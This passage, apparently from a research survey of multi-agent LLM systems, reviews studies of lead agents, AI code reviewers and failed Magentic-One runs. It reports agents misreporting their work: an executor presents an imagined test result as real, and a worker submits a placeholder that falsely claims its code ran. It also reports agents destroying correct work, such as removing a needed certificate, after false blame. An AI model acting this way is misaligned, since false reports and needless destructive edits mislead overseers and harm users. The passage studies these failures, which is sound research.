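The exact levels depend on the judge model, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the overstatements it flagged as material. The pattern still matters for hierarchies, because a lead that receives short reports is closer to an agent with search snippets than to one with full documents. If a worker's report leaves out a limitation, no instruction to the lead can restore it. RI-Bench's committee chairs had the complete submissions, so their failure rates may be lower than those of a lead that sees only summaries.

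A condition can remain in the text but no longer read as a requirement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with handoffs that turned a required approval into a caveat. Restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

### Comparing models by one score

Xie, Zhang and colleagues combine the three failure rates into a single role-integrity score. If m is the rate of majority-following, e the rate of error adoption and l the rate of limitation loss, then

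RI = 1 − (m + e + l) / 3.

When the prompt gave only the role, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.86 and GLM-5.3 lowest at 0.55. Listing the duties raised every model's score, though Opus 5 rose only to 0.87. Below first place, general ability did not predict the ranking well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked sixth on that index but third on role integrity.

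A developer should look at the separate rates before the average. A model that passed every court case and failed everything else would score 0.33. The score also counts every decision that agrees with a generic majority as a failure, even when the model would have made the same decision from the paper alone.

The software an agent runs in can also affect its score. The researchers reran two models on 20 especially difficult cases from each test. With the duties listed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.16 higher in its developer's own agent software than in the software used for the main study, mostly because it kept more limitations. GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed between two programs. But Sol scored 0.08 or 0.12 higher, depending on the prompt, when rerun in the original software, so small differences between models may be variation from run to run.

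RI-Bench also does not show that hierarchy causes these failures, because the study did not give the same material to an agent without a senior role for comparison. Its subordinates were fixed texts, so a chair could not ask a reviewer for evidence and a witness could not object to a misleading summary. The results are therefore most relevant to systems in which workers report once and stop.

### Why a checkable fact fares better

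A judge can find out what the lower court decided from one passage in the record. The chair has to judge how much a missing experiment matters and whether the idea is new enough to deserve acceptance. It can't settle these questions by finding a passage in the paper, so it may reasonably treat other reviewers' opinions as evidence.

The court task also practically forced the judge to look up the answer, because its instructions required the judge to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's ruling. About 90% of the planted errors concerned that ruling or the procedural state of the case. The area chair had no similar instruction to verify particular claims in the reviews. The judges may also have remembered the real cases from training, so the low error rate does not prove that they consulted the record. A lead checking a worker's report on a private codebase would have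 no such memory.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that uncertainty makes other agents' opinions more influential. They tested 12 open models. Each model first answered a question correctly on its own, then saw it again with the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. Each tended to switch more often on the kinds of task that were hardest for the other models (average rank correlation 0.48). When one of the seven peers gave the correct answer instead, the average barely changed (14.1%), although the four largest models switched slightly less. Unlike these peers, the dissenter in RI-Bench had the advantage of giving reasons.

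A misleading majority can also do more harm than a correct one does good. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, 62.9% of the models' correct answers became wrong, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed with each other. When the peers were unanimously right, 51.5% of the models' wrong answers became right, compared with 32.7% when the peers disagreed. Wrong peers may have had the larger effect partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Asking the models to reflect before finalising their answers made them less likely to change their answers at all, much as the list of duties in RI-Bench made chairs less likely to follow a well-argued majority.

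The gap between 2.9% and 48% still exaggerates the advantage of checkable facts, because only one lawyer makes the false statement in court, while three of the four reviewers oppose ICLR's decision. Repeating the planted fact is also always an error, but siding with the majority isn't always one. A fairer comparison would have three reviewers make the same false claim about the paper, for example that it reports no baseline when one of its tables does. If the chairs still rejected the claim, that would be good evidence that they can resist a majority when the file contains the answer.

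## AI code reviewers that approve faulty work or reject sound work

A code reviewer has an advantage over the conference chairs in RI-Bench because running a program can often show whether it works. AI reviewers still make false approvals, which let faulty work through, and false rejections, which send sound work back. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models on patches (proposed changes to existing code). Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers approved 45% to 78% of the faulty patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the sound ones.

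### What an approval rate leaves out

The false approval rate, a, is the share of faulty work that a reviewer approves. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of sound work that it rejects. If a share w of the submissions is faulty, the reviewer approves

wa + (1 − w)(1 − r)

of everything it sees. An approval rate gives only this total, which is why Seymour Cash's rate of about 89% could reflect either good judgment or rubber-stamping.

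A reviewer's value also depends on how much of the work it checks is faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort approved 47% of faulty patches and rejected 6% of sound ones. Among patches for Django, a Python web framework, that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% were faulty. At that rate, 83.3% of the patches Opus received would be sound, compared with 90.9% of those it approved. If half the patches it received were faulty, a third of those it approved would be faulty too.

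### Faults that have already passed a test suite

Shen and colleagues chose 90 patches that would be hard to judge. Coding agents had written them for real Django issues, and all had passed the benchmark's original tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as faulty and 35 as sound. The reviewers could read the issue and the whole repository and run commands, but had no access to the stricter tests or the internet. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

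| Model | False approvals: low, medium, high effort | False rejections: low, medium, high effort |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

More effort improved the reviews, with diminishing returns for Opus, the strongest model. Raising its effort from low to medium cost $0.41 for each additional faulty patch it caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30.

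The false approval rates may be overestimates, because the stricter tests sometimes demand more than the issue asked for. An AI model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 faulty patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium or high effort approved one of the six patches with a clear requirement. Six patches are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that reviewers do better when the requirement is clear.

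Reviewers also do much better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six models from six companies on 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The models approved only about 1% of the buggy ones. Selection probably explains the gap, because the Django faults had already survived one round of testing, whereas Farrag's bugs were in small, self-contained functions with a written requirement.

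Farrag was repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen, whose *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct code, and do so more often when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. With the older models in that study, false rejections rose from an average of 41.9% to 60.7%. With the newer models Farrag tested, they rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. Many of these rejections were right, because 79 programs that the benchmarks counted as correct failed on valid inputs. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

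Even a low false rejection rate can produce many false alarms when most work is sound. Farrag estimates that 35% of rejections would concern correct code if 10% of programs were buggy and the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. The figure falls to 12% if 30% of programs are buggy. A lead agent with good workers therefore has more reason to question a rejection than one with poor workers.

### The same reviewer with different evidence

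*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept each reviewer fixed and changed what it could see. The researchers collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to resolve issues in Python projects. Hidden tests marked 101 as faulty, most often because the patch left something out. In one case, a Django feature was supposed to reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a check and a test for it, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patched code still accepted 1.

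Omissions like this are hard to spot in a patch, which shows only what the author changed. Given only the patch, Llama 3.1 8B approved all nine omissions in a small development set. Guo and colleagues then tried two richer kinds of evidence on 122 other attempts, 90 of them faulty. The first was a set of organised but unchecked notes on the requirements, the changes and what might be missing. The second added the results of the official tests. Reviewers could also answer that they were uncertain.

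| Reviewer | Unchecked notes: faulty rejected | Unchecked notes: sound rejected | Test results: faulty rejected | Test results: sound rejected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

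With unchecked notes, all six reviewers rejected sound and faulty work at similar rates, so a rejection was little evidence of a fault. Llama rejected sound patches slightly more often than faulty ones. It also caught the most faults, so a measure of caught faults alone would have ranked it best.

The official tests also defined which patches were faulty, so the second condition in effect gave the reviewers the answer. It measures how well they use a decisive check. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 47% of sound patches. In a separate set of sound patches, small models sometimes justified a rejection by writing that the tests had failed when the evidence they were given showed a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

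New work rarely comes with official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write one for each patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which confirmed that it was sensitive to some missing behaviour. Of the patches that still failed, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were sound. That is about the same as the share of sound patches in the whole set, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was sound. Both figures come from few cases, because the automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 attempts. An 8B reviewer judged the rest and produced 19 of the system's 21 false rejections. Overall, the system rejected 76% of faulty attempts and 66% of sound ones.

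### Why reviewers approve faulty work

Missing context is the cause with the best experimental support, because Guo and colleagues changed the evidence but not the reviewer. In another test, they deleted a branch from correct patches and told the reviewer what was missing. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama's from 7% to 100%. A reviewer in a real team, however, has to work out for itself what is missing.

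Shared blind spots are harder to isolate. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace most human reviewers, but concedes that a model may miss the kind of flaw it tends to write. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. Results from Shen and colleagues allow a rough test of this proposal. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the 55 faulty patches and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, but the same 21 got past both. If their mistakes had been independent, about 13 would have got past both. Requiring both approvals would still have let through 38% of the faulty patches, and would have blocked between four and six of the 35 sound ones.

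Some of this overlap may be legitimate agreement about patches whose labels are doubtful, and models from different companies might overlap less. RI-Bench raised the same question about two senior agents running on one model. Running the same reviewer twice is even less useful. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, every verdict stayed the same.

AI reviewers can miss faults even when a different model wrote the code, as with the Django patches, which came from many different agents. A review by the same model can still be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 tasks. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own work added more than Claude's, which added little. Claude had spent more than twice as long on each first attempt, so it may already have caught the errors that a review would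 find.

Tests can hide a fault when the code's author wrote them, because an author that overlooks a case is likely to leave it out of the tests too. The Django patch that accepted the number 1 came with its own test of the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often author-written tests hide faults, so the evidence for this problem is weaker than the evidence about missing context.

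Reviewers may also approve faulty patches because they are reluctant to reject work. Across all models and settings, Shen and colleagues' reviewers approved a faulty patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback described the defect that made the patch faulty. The prompt told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so some may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the problem was outside the scope of the issue. Farrag's reviewers rejected 99% of buggy programs, which is evidence against a general reluctance to reject. A lead agent that reads only the verdict would miss the defects described in those 111 reviews.

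Opus approved some patches with very little checking. At low effort, it skipped its reasoning step in 18 reviews and approved the patch in all 18, including six faulty ones. A higher effort setting almost eliminated this behavior. Opus may also have relied on memory instead of checking. It could often reproduce the official fix from the issue text alone, presumably because it had seen the fix in training. When a review relied heavily on this memory, Opus approved 71% of the faulty patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have been comparing the patch with the fix it remembered instead of with the issue, although those patches may also have been harder to judge.

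### Reviews that counted without taking place

A reviewer's error rates apply only to reviews that took place, but Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that their own software sometimes recorded a review as complete when it was not valid. In their system, a coding agent finishes its answer and an agent from another company then comments on it. They ran 20 such pairs using Codex and Claude. In eight, the reviewer raised a point that a separate Claude model judged important (95% interval 19% to 64%). Nobody established how many of the 20 answers were faulty, so the study gives no false approval rate.

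Xu and Chen then looked for ways in which the software could mistake a failed review for a successful one, and found three:

- The reviewer received only part of the material. In simulations, the software accepted a clean verdict even when 1% of the text had arrived.
- The user cancelled the review while the reviewer's program was shutting down.
- The reviewer's program ended with an error after it had printed a properly formatted verdict.

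They found the third fault after collecting 25 observations for a follow-up study. The software had not recorded whether each program ended normally, so they could not tell which observations were affected. They set all 25 aside and started again.

In other systems, the review takes place but has no effect. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-research system in which a worker agent analyses data and two reviewers check its methods. In four of the seven reported projects, the worker acknowledged a request for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. In another, it sent the reviewers a placeholder with a comment claiming that the code had run successfully. Both reviewers rejected the placeholder, but the worker went straight on to its final answer. The published numbers came from the real analysis, which the worker had done earlier, but no reviewer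 had approved the code for it.

Tests can also fail silently. Farrag found that one set of benchmark tests in the original experiment defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones.

### Damage from mistaken criticism

Adding more critics is a common response to false approvals, but it can introduce new errors. Reviewers in the same climate system sometimes invented plausible-sounding physical constraints. When two of them made the same false criticism, the worker accepted it and broke correct code. This happened even though the reviewers in these projects came from different model families and the worker had explicit instructions to reject any criticism that contradicted its measured results.

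Pantiukhin and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and their reviewers also made valuable corrections. In a study of El Niño, the worker had ranked climate models partly by whether their natural fluctuations occurred on the observed dates, which such simulations are not designed to reproduce. The worker switched to a fairer measure after the reviewers intervened.

Reviewers that edit code themselves can do similar damage. In one case from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a reviewer discarded a correct invariant, and its replacement failed the hidden tests.

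Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured how agents respond when someone wrongly blames their work. Each of the 365 tasks began with correct work, followed by a false claim in a message, document or other source that the work had caused a later problem. The agent had records supporting the work but could not reach the systems containing the facts that would disprove the claim. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Mao and colleagues replayed later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, to see whether the agent had broken anything.

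Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged its work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models often damaged their work after finding evidence that supported it. Claude Opus 5 did damage in 19.7% of runs, and in 59% of those it had already cited such evidence. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

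Accusations did more harm when they came with authority. In those tasks, an average of 36% of the replayed events failed, the highest figure for any kind of pressure. The average was also 36% in tasks that involved delegating work to subagents. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall rates because the tasks differed in other ways too, but they suggest that a lead's mistaken criticism could be especially destructive.

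Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without any, the agents damaged their work in 41.9% of runs. A standing rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut this to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when an agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence cut it to 10.8%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore did not measure how many justified corrections these safeguards would also have blocked.

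Whether a critic helps on balance depends on how good the work already is. Farrag ran the fixes that reviewers proposed. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. When it rejected a program that was really correct, its edit broke the program or failed to run 29% of the time (95% interval 14% to 44%). Suppose a team applied every proposed fix automatically:

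| Faulty programs per 100 | Faulty programs repaired | Sound programs broken |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

At these rates, the reviewer does more harm than good when fewer than about 2% of programs are faulty. A second critic that finds mostly the same faults would add few repairs, but each new false alarm would put another sound program at risk. Running the existing tests before accepting an edit would prevent some breakages.

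### What running the code adds

One external check can outweigh the opinions of many agents. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to refute the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Some developers therefore take the final decision away from the reviewer. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing team in which an early version of the reviewer was confidently wrong and blocked correct code. The developers made the reviewer's comments advisory, and the system now accepts code only if it passes when run. This protects correct code from a mistaken reviewer, but it relies on good tests. For problems without prepared tests, ExecuGraph has a language model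 write them, and if that fails, it checks only that the code runs without an error.

The benefit also depends on what gets run. Farrag showed reviewers the results of running the examples in each program's requirement. False rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points and false approvals by 0.5, and with corrected labels the effect on false rejections was too small to distinguish from zero. A few examples rarely include the unusual inputs on which reviewers and programs fail. In a separate test, a coding agent could run any command. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, and it ran the submitted program unchanged only once. The agent approved none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones.

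Finally, running code doesn't show a reviewer what the code should do. Shen and colleagues examined all 27 false rejections in their study. In 18 of them, the reviewer had found a real defect, but the official fix had the same defect. Another five concerned real defects outside the scope of the issue. More testing would only have confirmed these defects. To avoid the false rejections, the reviewers needed information about what the requester would accept, which in a hierarchy would usually have to come from the lead.

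## Failed Magentic-One runs: evidence that never reached the answer

Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft Research, has a lead agent that keeps written notes on the facts, the plan and the team's progress. Even with these notes, the team left evidence of its mistakes unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 29 failed Magentic-One runs and found that in 90% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run ended. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 41%, but no response fully removed the error.

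### A lead that keeps a ledger

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a lead called the Orchestrator and four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. A run goes as follows:

1. The Orchestrator writes a task ledger. It lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses.
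2. It adds a plan that assigns each step to a worker.
3. Before each step, it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the task complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next, and with what instruction?
4. If the team is looping or stuck, a counter goes up. When the counter passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts.
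5. At the end, the Orchestrator reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives an answer or its best guess.

The ledgers seem to help. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler lead that only chose which agent acted next, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning. The best version of the full team solved 38% of GAIA's test questions, compared with 92% for people.

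But a ledger can also spread an error to every agent, because they all receive the fact sheet and the plan. Workers send less information back to the Orchestrator. *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with other designs, reports that workers pass on their reflections on what their tools returned, not their whole context. WebSurfer does send a screenshot with its description, so the Orchestrator can sometimes see what the description leaves out. If the team replans, the workers lose their contexts and can use an earlier finding only if the Orchestrator wrote it into the ledger or repeats it in an instruction.

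### The Who&When collection

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. Magentic-One produced 58 of them. The other 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question. The questions came from GAIA and from AssistantBench, where a typical task is to find supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago that sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15.

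Three experts named the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. An action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would make the failed run succeed. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts.

The experts had to judge from the logs whether a correction would have made the run succeed. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In the Magentic-One runs, they blamed WebSurfer most often. But a worker can make the decisive error by acting on a mistake already in the lead's ledger.

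### From the first error to the final answer

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. They traced 95 failed runs, including 29 from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent's teams. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, where agents reused it, what evidence contradicted it and how the team responded.

In the Who&When runs, the error typically began 18% of the way through. An agent usually formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Across all 95 runs, agents reused the error a median of five times (range two to eight) before the failure appeared. Wang and colleagues call each reuse a hop. In Magentic-One, a median of 18 steps separated the first error from the failed output, compared with 5 in CaptainAgent's shorter runs.

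In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the first error before the step that the human experts had called decisive, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption. Counts of failures by agent, such as those in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, may therefore understate the lead's part if they attribute a failure to the worker that acted on the assumption.

In 10 runs, CaptainAgent's manager caused the failure before any work began by giving its group a garbled or different task, so the agents never received the user's question.

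These records depend on Claude's reading of the logs, and nobody has checked the accuracy of that reading by hand on a sample. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. In the Who&When runs, it chose the same step as the human experts 45% of the time and came within one step of their choice 59% of the time. Claude and the experts were answering different questions, so their choices need not match, but the individual records are still less certain than the overall pattern.

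### One run from start to finish

HyperAgent, a coding team with a planner in charge, provides an especially clear example. Its task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in which a slider blocked input to other controls. Wang and colleagues describe the run:

1. The planner worked through seven rounds and delegated six pieces of work. Four went to a navigator that explored the code, one to an editor and the last to an executor that ran tests.
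2. After the team had changed the code, the executor wrote a test script and ran it.
3. The script opened a chart window that someone had to operate by hand. Nobody did, so the only output was a routine message about fonts.
4. The executor noted that the test needed a person. But its report to the planner listed the steps of the test and concluded that the problem "has been resolved".
5. The report ended with a qualification: "The above output is just an example".
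6. The planner thanked the executor for the results, declared that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

The lead planner received the decisive qualification along with a confident conclusion that contradicted it, but repeated only the conclusion. The executor was also at fault because it reported an imagined result as if the test had taken place. If the planner had required the test's actual output, it would have found only the message about fonts.

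### Four ways to lose a finding

A worker's finding can disappear at several points on its way to the answer, and a log does not always show where.

| What happens | What a log must contain to show it |
| :- | :- |
| The worker never reports the finding | Everything the worker saw, and its report |
| A summary leaves it out | The text before and after the summary |
| The lead reads it but gives other evidence more weight | The lead's reasons |
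| An agent acknowledges it but does not change the plan | The acknowledgement and the next steps |

Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence in 68 of their 95 runs. In 32 of these, the evidence was present when the error began. Agents acted on it in only 7 of the 68.

In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. This kind of loss is easy to see in logs because the agent writes down both the problem and its decision to continue.

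In another 41 runs, the evidence was in some agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. A worker may have read a fact on a web page and left it out of its report, or the lead may have received the fact and never mentioned it. Reading the messages in order can often separate these two cases, but it cannot show whether a lead in the second case overlooked the fact or considered it and preferred other evidence. An experimenter could test this by repeating the fact in the next message to the lead and rerunning the rest of the task. If the lead then changed its answer, it had probably overlooked the fact.

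Even telling whether a worker never found a fact or found it but did not report it can be difficult. Zhang and colleagues' experts sometimes had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the information was there. RI-Bench avoided this problem with its witnesses' limitations because the researchers had planted those limitations and could check whether they were kept.

### Noticing a problem without fixing it

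The Orchestrator's progress ledger is good at detecting loops, and problems were flagged more often in Magentic-One's runs (41%) than in runs by CaptainAgent's teams (25%). The usual response was a new plan or another attempt. Agents responded to problems in 34 of all 95 runs. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop. Suppose the ledger gives the wrong year for a report. After several failed searches, the lead might tell WebSurfer to try another search engine, but WebSurfer would still look for a report from the wrong year. Returning to an earlier saved state would often not help either, because in 56 of the 95 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and the team would have repeated it.

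Wang and colleagues judged that in 74% of runs, a separate reviewer could have found the error by reading the unused evidence. They did not rerun any tasks with such a reviewer.

In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked one of the Orchestrator's requests and the run crashed, for reasons unrelated to the agents' judgment. In 25 of these, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human experts had blamed an agent other than the Orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. A text search found the crashes, so the count does not depend on Claude's annotations.

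In 55% of the 29 traced runs, the software produced the final answer, so the Orchestrator never carried out the synthesis. It might have used the evidence if those runs had continued. The 90% figure therefore shows that evidence against the error was usually available, but not that the lead would have left it out of a finished answer.

### What the failure counts include

Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) had already sorted team failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. "Information withholding" covers an agent that does not report a finding, and "ignored other agent's input" covers one that does not use a finding it receives. Three annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88), but they were compared on only 15 runs. An AI judge labelled the main dataset of 1,642 runs.

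These labels describe symptoms, and the same symptom can have many causes. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification". The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A reviewer that checked the source of every fact might catch the invented facts, but it could still approve a correct answer to the wrong question.

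In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied a new set of labels on a much larger scale. Their teams of three to seven agents attempted 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and coding, and got 3,543 wrong. The researchers labelled the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round. A run could receive several labels.

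| Label | Failed runs | Share of the 3,211 labelled failures | Share of all 7,300 runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Moderator or hierarchy failure | 1,379 | 42.9% | 18.9% |
| Unstable coordination | 856 | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Weak oversight between rounds | 348 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Failed aggregation or final selection | 219 | 6.8% | 3.0% |

The last three rows are subtypes of the first. The right-hand column shows what share of all runs both failed and received the label, so successful runs with the same problem don't add to it.

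The figure of 42.9% overstates the role of leads. Most of it is unstable coordination, which includes groups whose answers drift or flip back and forth, and which can happen with no agent in charge. In the standard debates, a moderator chose the answer only if the agents still disagreed after the last round. The category closest to a failed synthesis is failed final selection, where the team's output was wrong even though its agents had provided useful signals. It occurred in 6.8% of the labelled failures, which could underestimate the problem in systems such as Magentic-One, where the lead always writes the answer.

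Other labels more closely describe the loss of a finding. Agents ignored a useful correction, warning or test result in 494 failures (15.4%), and ignored or did not share evidence in 300 (9.3%). Poor information sharing appears in only 29 (0.9%), probably because the agents read one another's answers and explanations after the first round, whereas workers in many hierarchies report only to the lead.

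Groups did not always adopt a correct answer that their agents had read. In 13.5% of debates, some agents started with the right answer but the group overrode them and settled on a wrong one. A correct minority won over a wrong majority in only 5.8%. Larger groups did worse. With seven agents, the group overrode a correct minority in 17.7% of debates and followed one in 2.5%.

Pitre and colleagues also compared designs on the same questions. Adding a hierarchy made answers less likely to oscillate but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

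### What failed runs leave out

Who&When contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often a lead agent uses the evidence it receives. When a lead notices a contradiction and corrects its plan, the run often succeeds and is therefore left out of the dataset.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a lead makes a mistake in 100 runs, and evidence of the mistake appears in all of them. The lead acts on the evidence in 60 runs, and 54 of them succeed. It does not act on it in the other 40, which all fail. The lead therefore did not act on the evidence in 40 of the 46 failed runs, or 87%. Wang and colleagues' figure was 88%, so their result is compatible with a lead that uses such evidence most of the time.

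The finding that no response removed the error is even less informative, because Wang and colleagues traced only errors whose consequences reached the failure, and that nearly guarantees the result. Agents repaired some other mistakes. In 11 runs, Claude placed the first error later than the human experts had, and in most of these the agents had fixed the error the experts considered decisive.

Pitre and colleagues partly corrected this bias by labelling 500 successful debates. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error, so a mistake in the record is poor evidence of why a run failed. Moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in 12.0% of successful runs and 42.5% of comparable failed runs. A wrong framing that persisted after a correction appeared in 8% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones. But the AI model that labelled the failed runs was told that they had failed and instructed to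 explain why, while the one that labelled the successful runs was not told the outcome. This difference could account for part of the gap.

Automated labels can also produce a false pattern. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, for example, describes a scoring problem that led the author to withdraw an earlier claim that sharing every agent's output spread errors through a team.

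A fairer study of Magentic-One would label successful and failed runs using the same instructions and hide each run's outcome from the annotator. It would also need newer models, since the agents originally ran on GPT-4o.

### Facts that only one agent has

Experimenters can avoid the bias by deciding in advance which agent knows what and counting every run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test from August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one.

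In 400 runs per model, groups of most models chose the right option 17% to 36% of the time, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the groups failed because the facts did not reach the other agents or did not persuade them.

The scores are low partly because the right option needed a majority of the four votes. If a tie does not count as a majority, four agents voting at random would choose the right option 31% of the time (5 in 16). Most models therefore did about as well as random voting or worse, even though each group had all the information it needed.

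Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A person may never mention a fact that only they know, or may not press it once the group seems to agree. The published scores do not show which happened more often among the agents. Counting how many decisive facts appeared in the discussion would help distinguish the two.

Anthropic describes no leader in these groups, so the test does not show how a hierarchy would perform. A lead could improve the results by asking each worker what it knows that the others might not, or worsen them, for example by settling on an answer after reading reports that mostly repeat the shared facts.

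Telling a lead to trust lone reports would risk making it accept false ones. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. A lead needs to accept correct lone reports and reject false ones, and a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical would improve one at the expense of the other.

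## Teams with and without a manager who can reject work

A lead agent that doubts a worker's output can often send it back. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) studied this power to reject work and require a revision, which they call loop-back authority. Teams with and without it wrote reports on the same 43 products. The reports from teams without it scored slightly higher. After a rejection, the text became more tentative but otherwise changed little.

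### The two teams

Each report assessed a gaming laptop for a business audience, using the product's specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A Researcher gathered the material, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report and a Critic compared its claims with the sources. A Manager passed the work from one agent to the next.

In the flat team, the Manager could comment, but its prompt said that it had no authority to reject work. In the hierarchical team, the Manager had "absolute authority" to send work back, up to twice per run. A worker that ignored an order to redo work faced no penalty.

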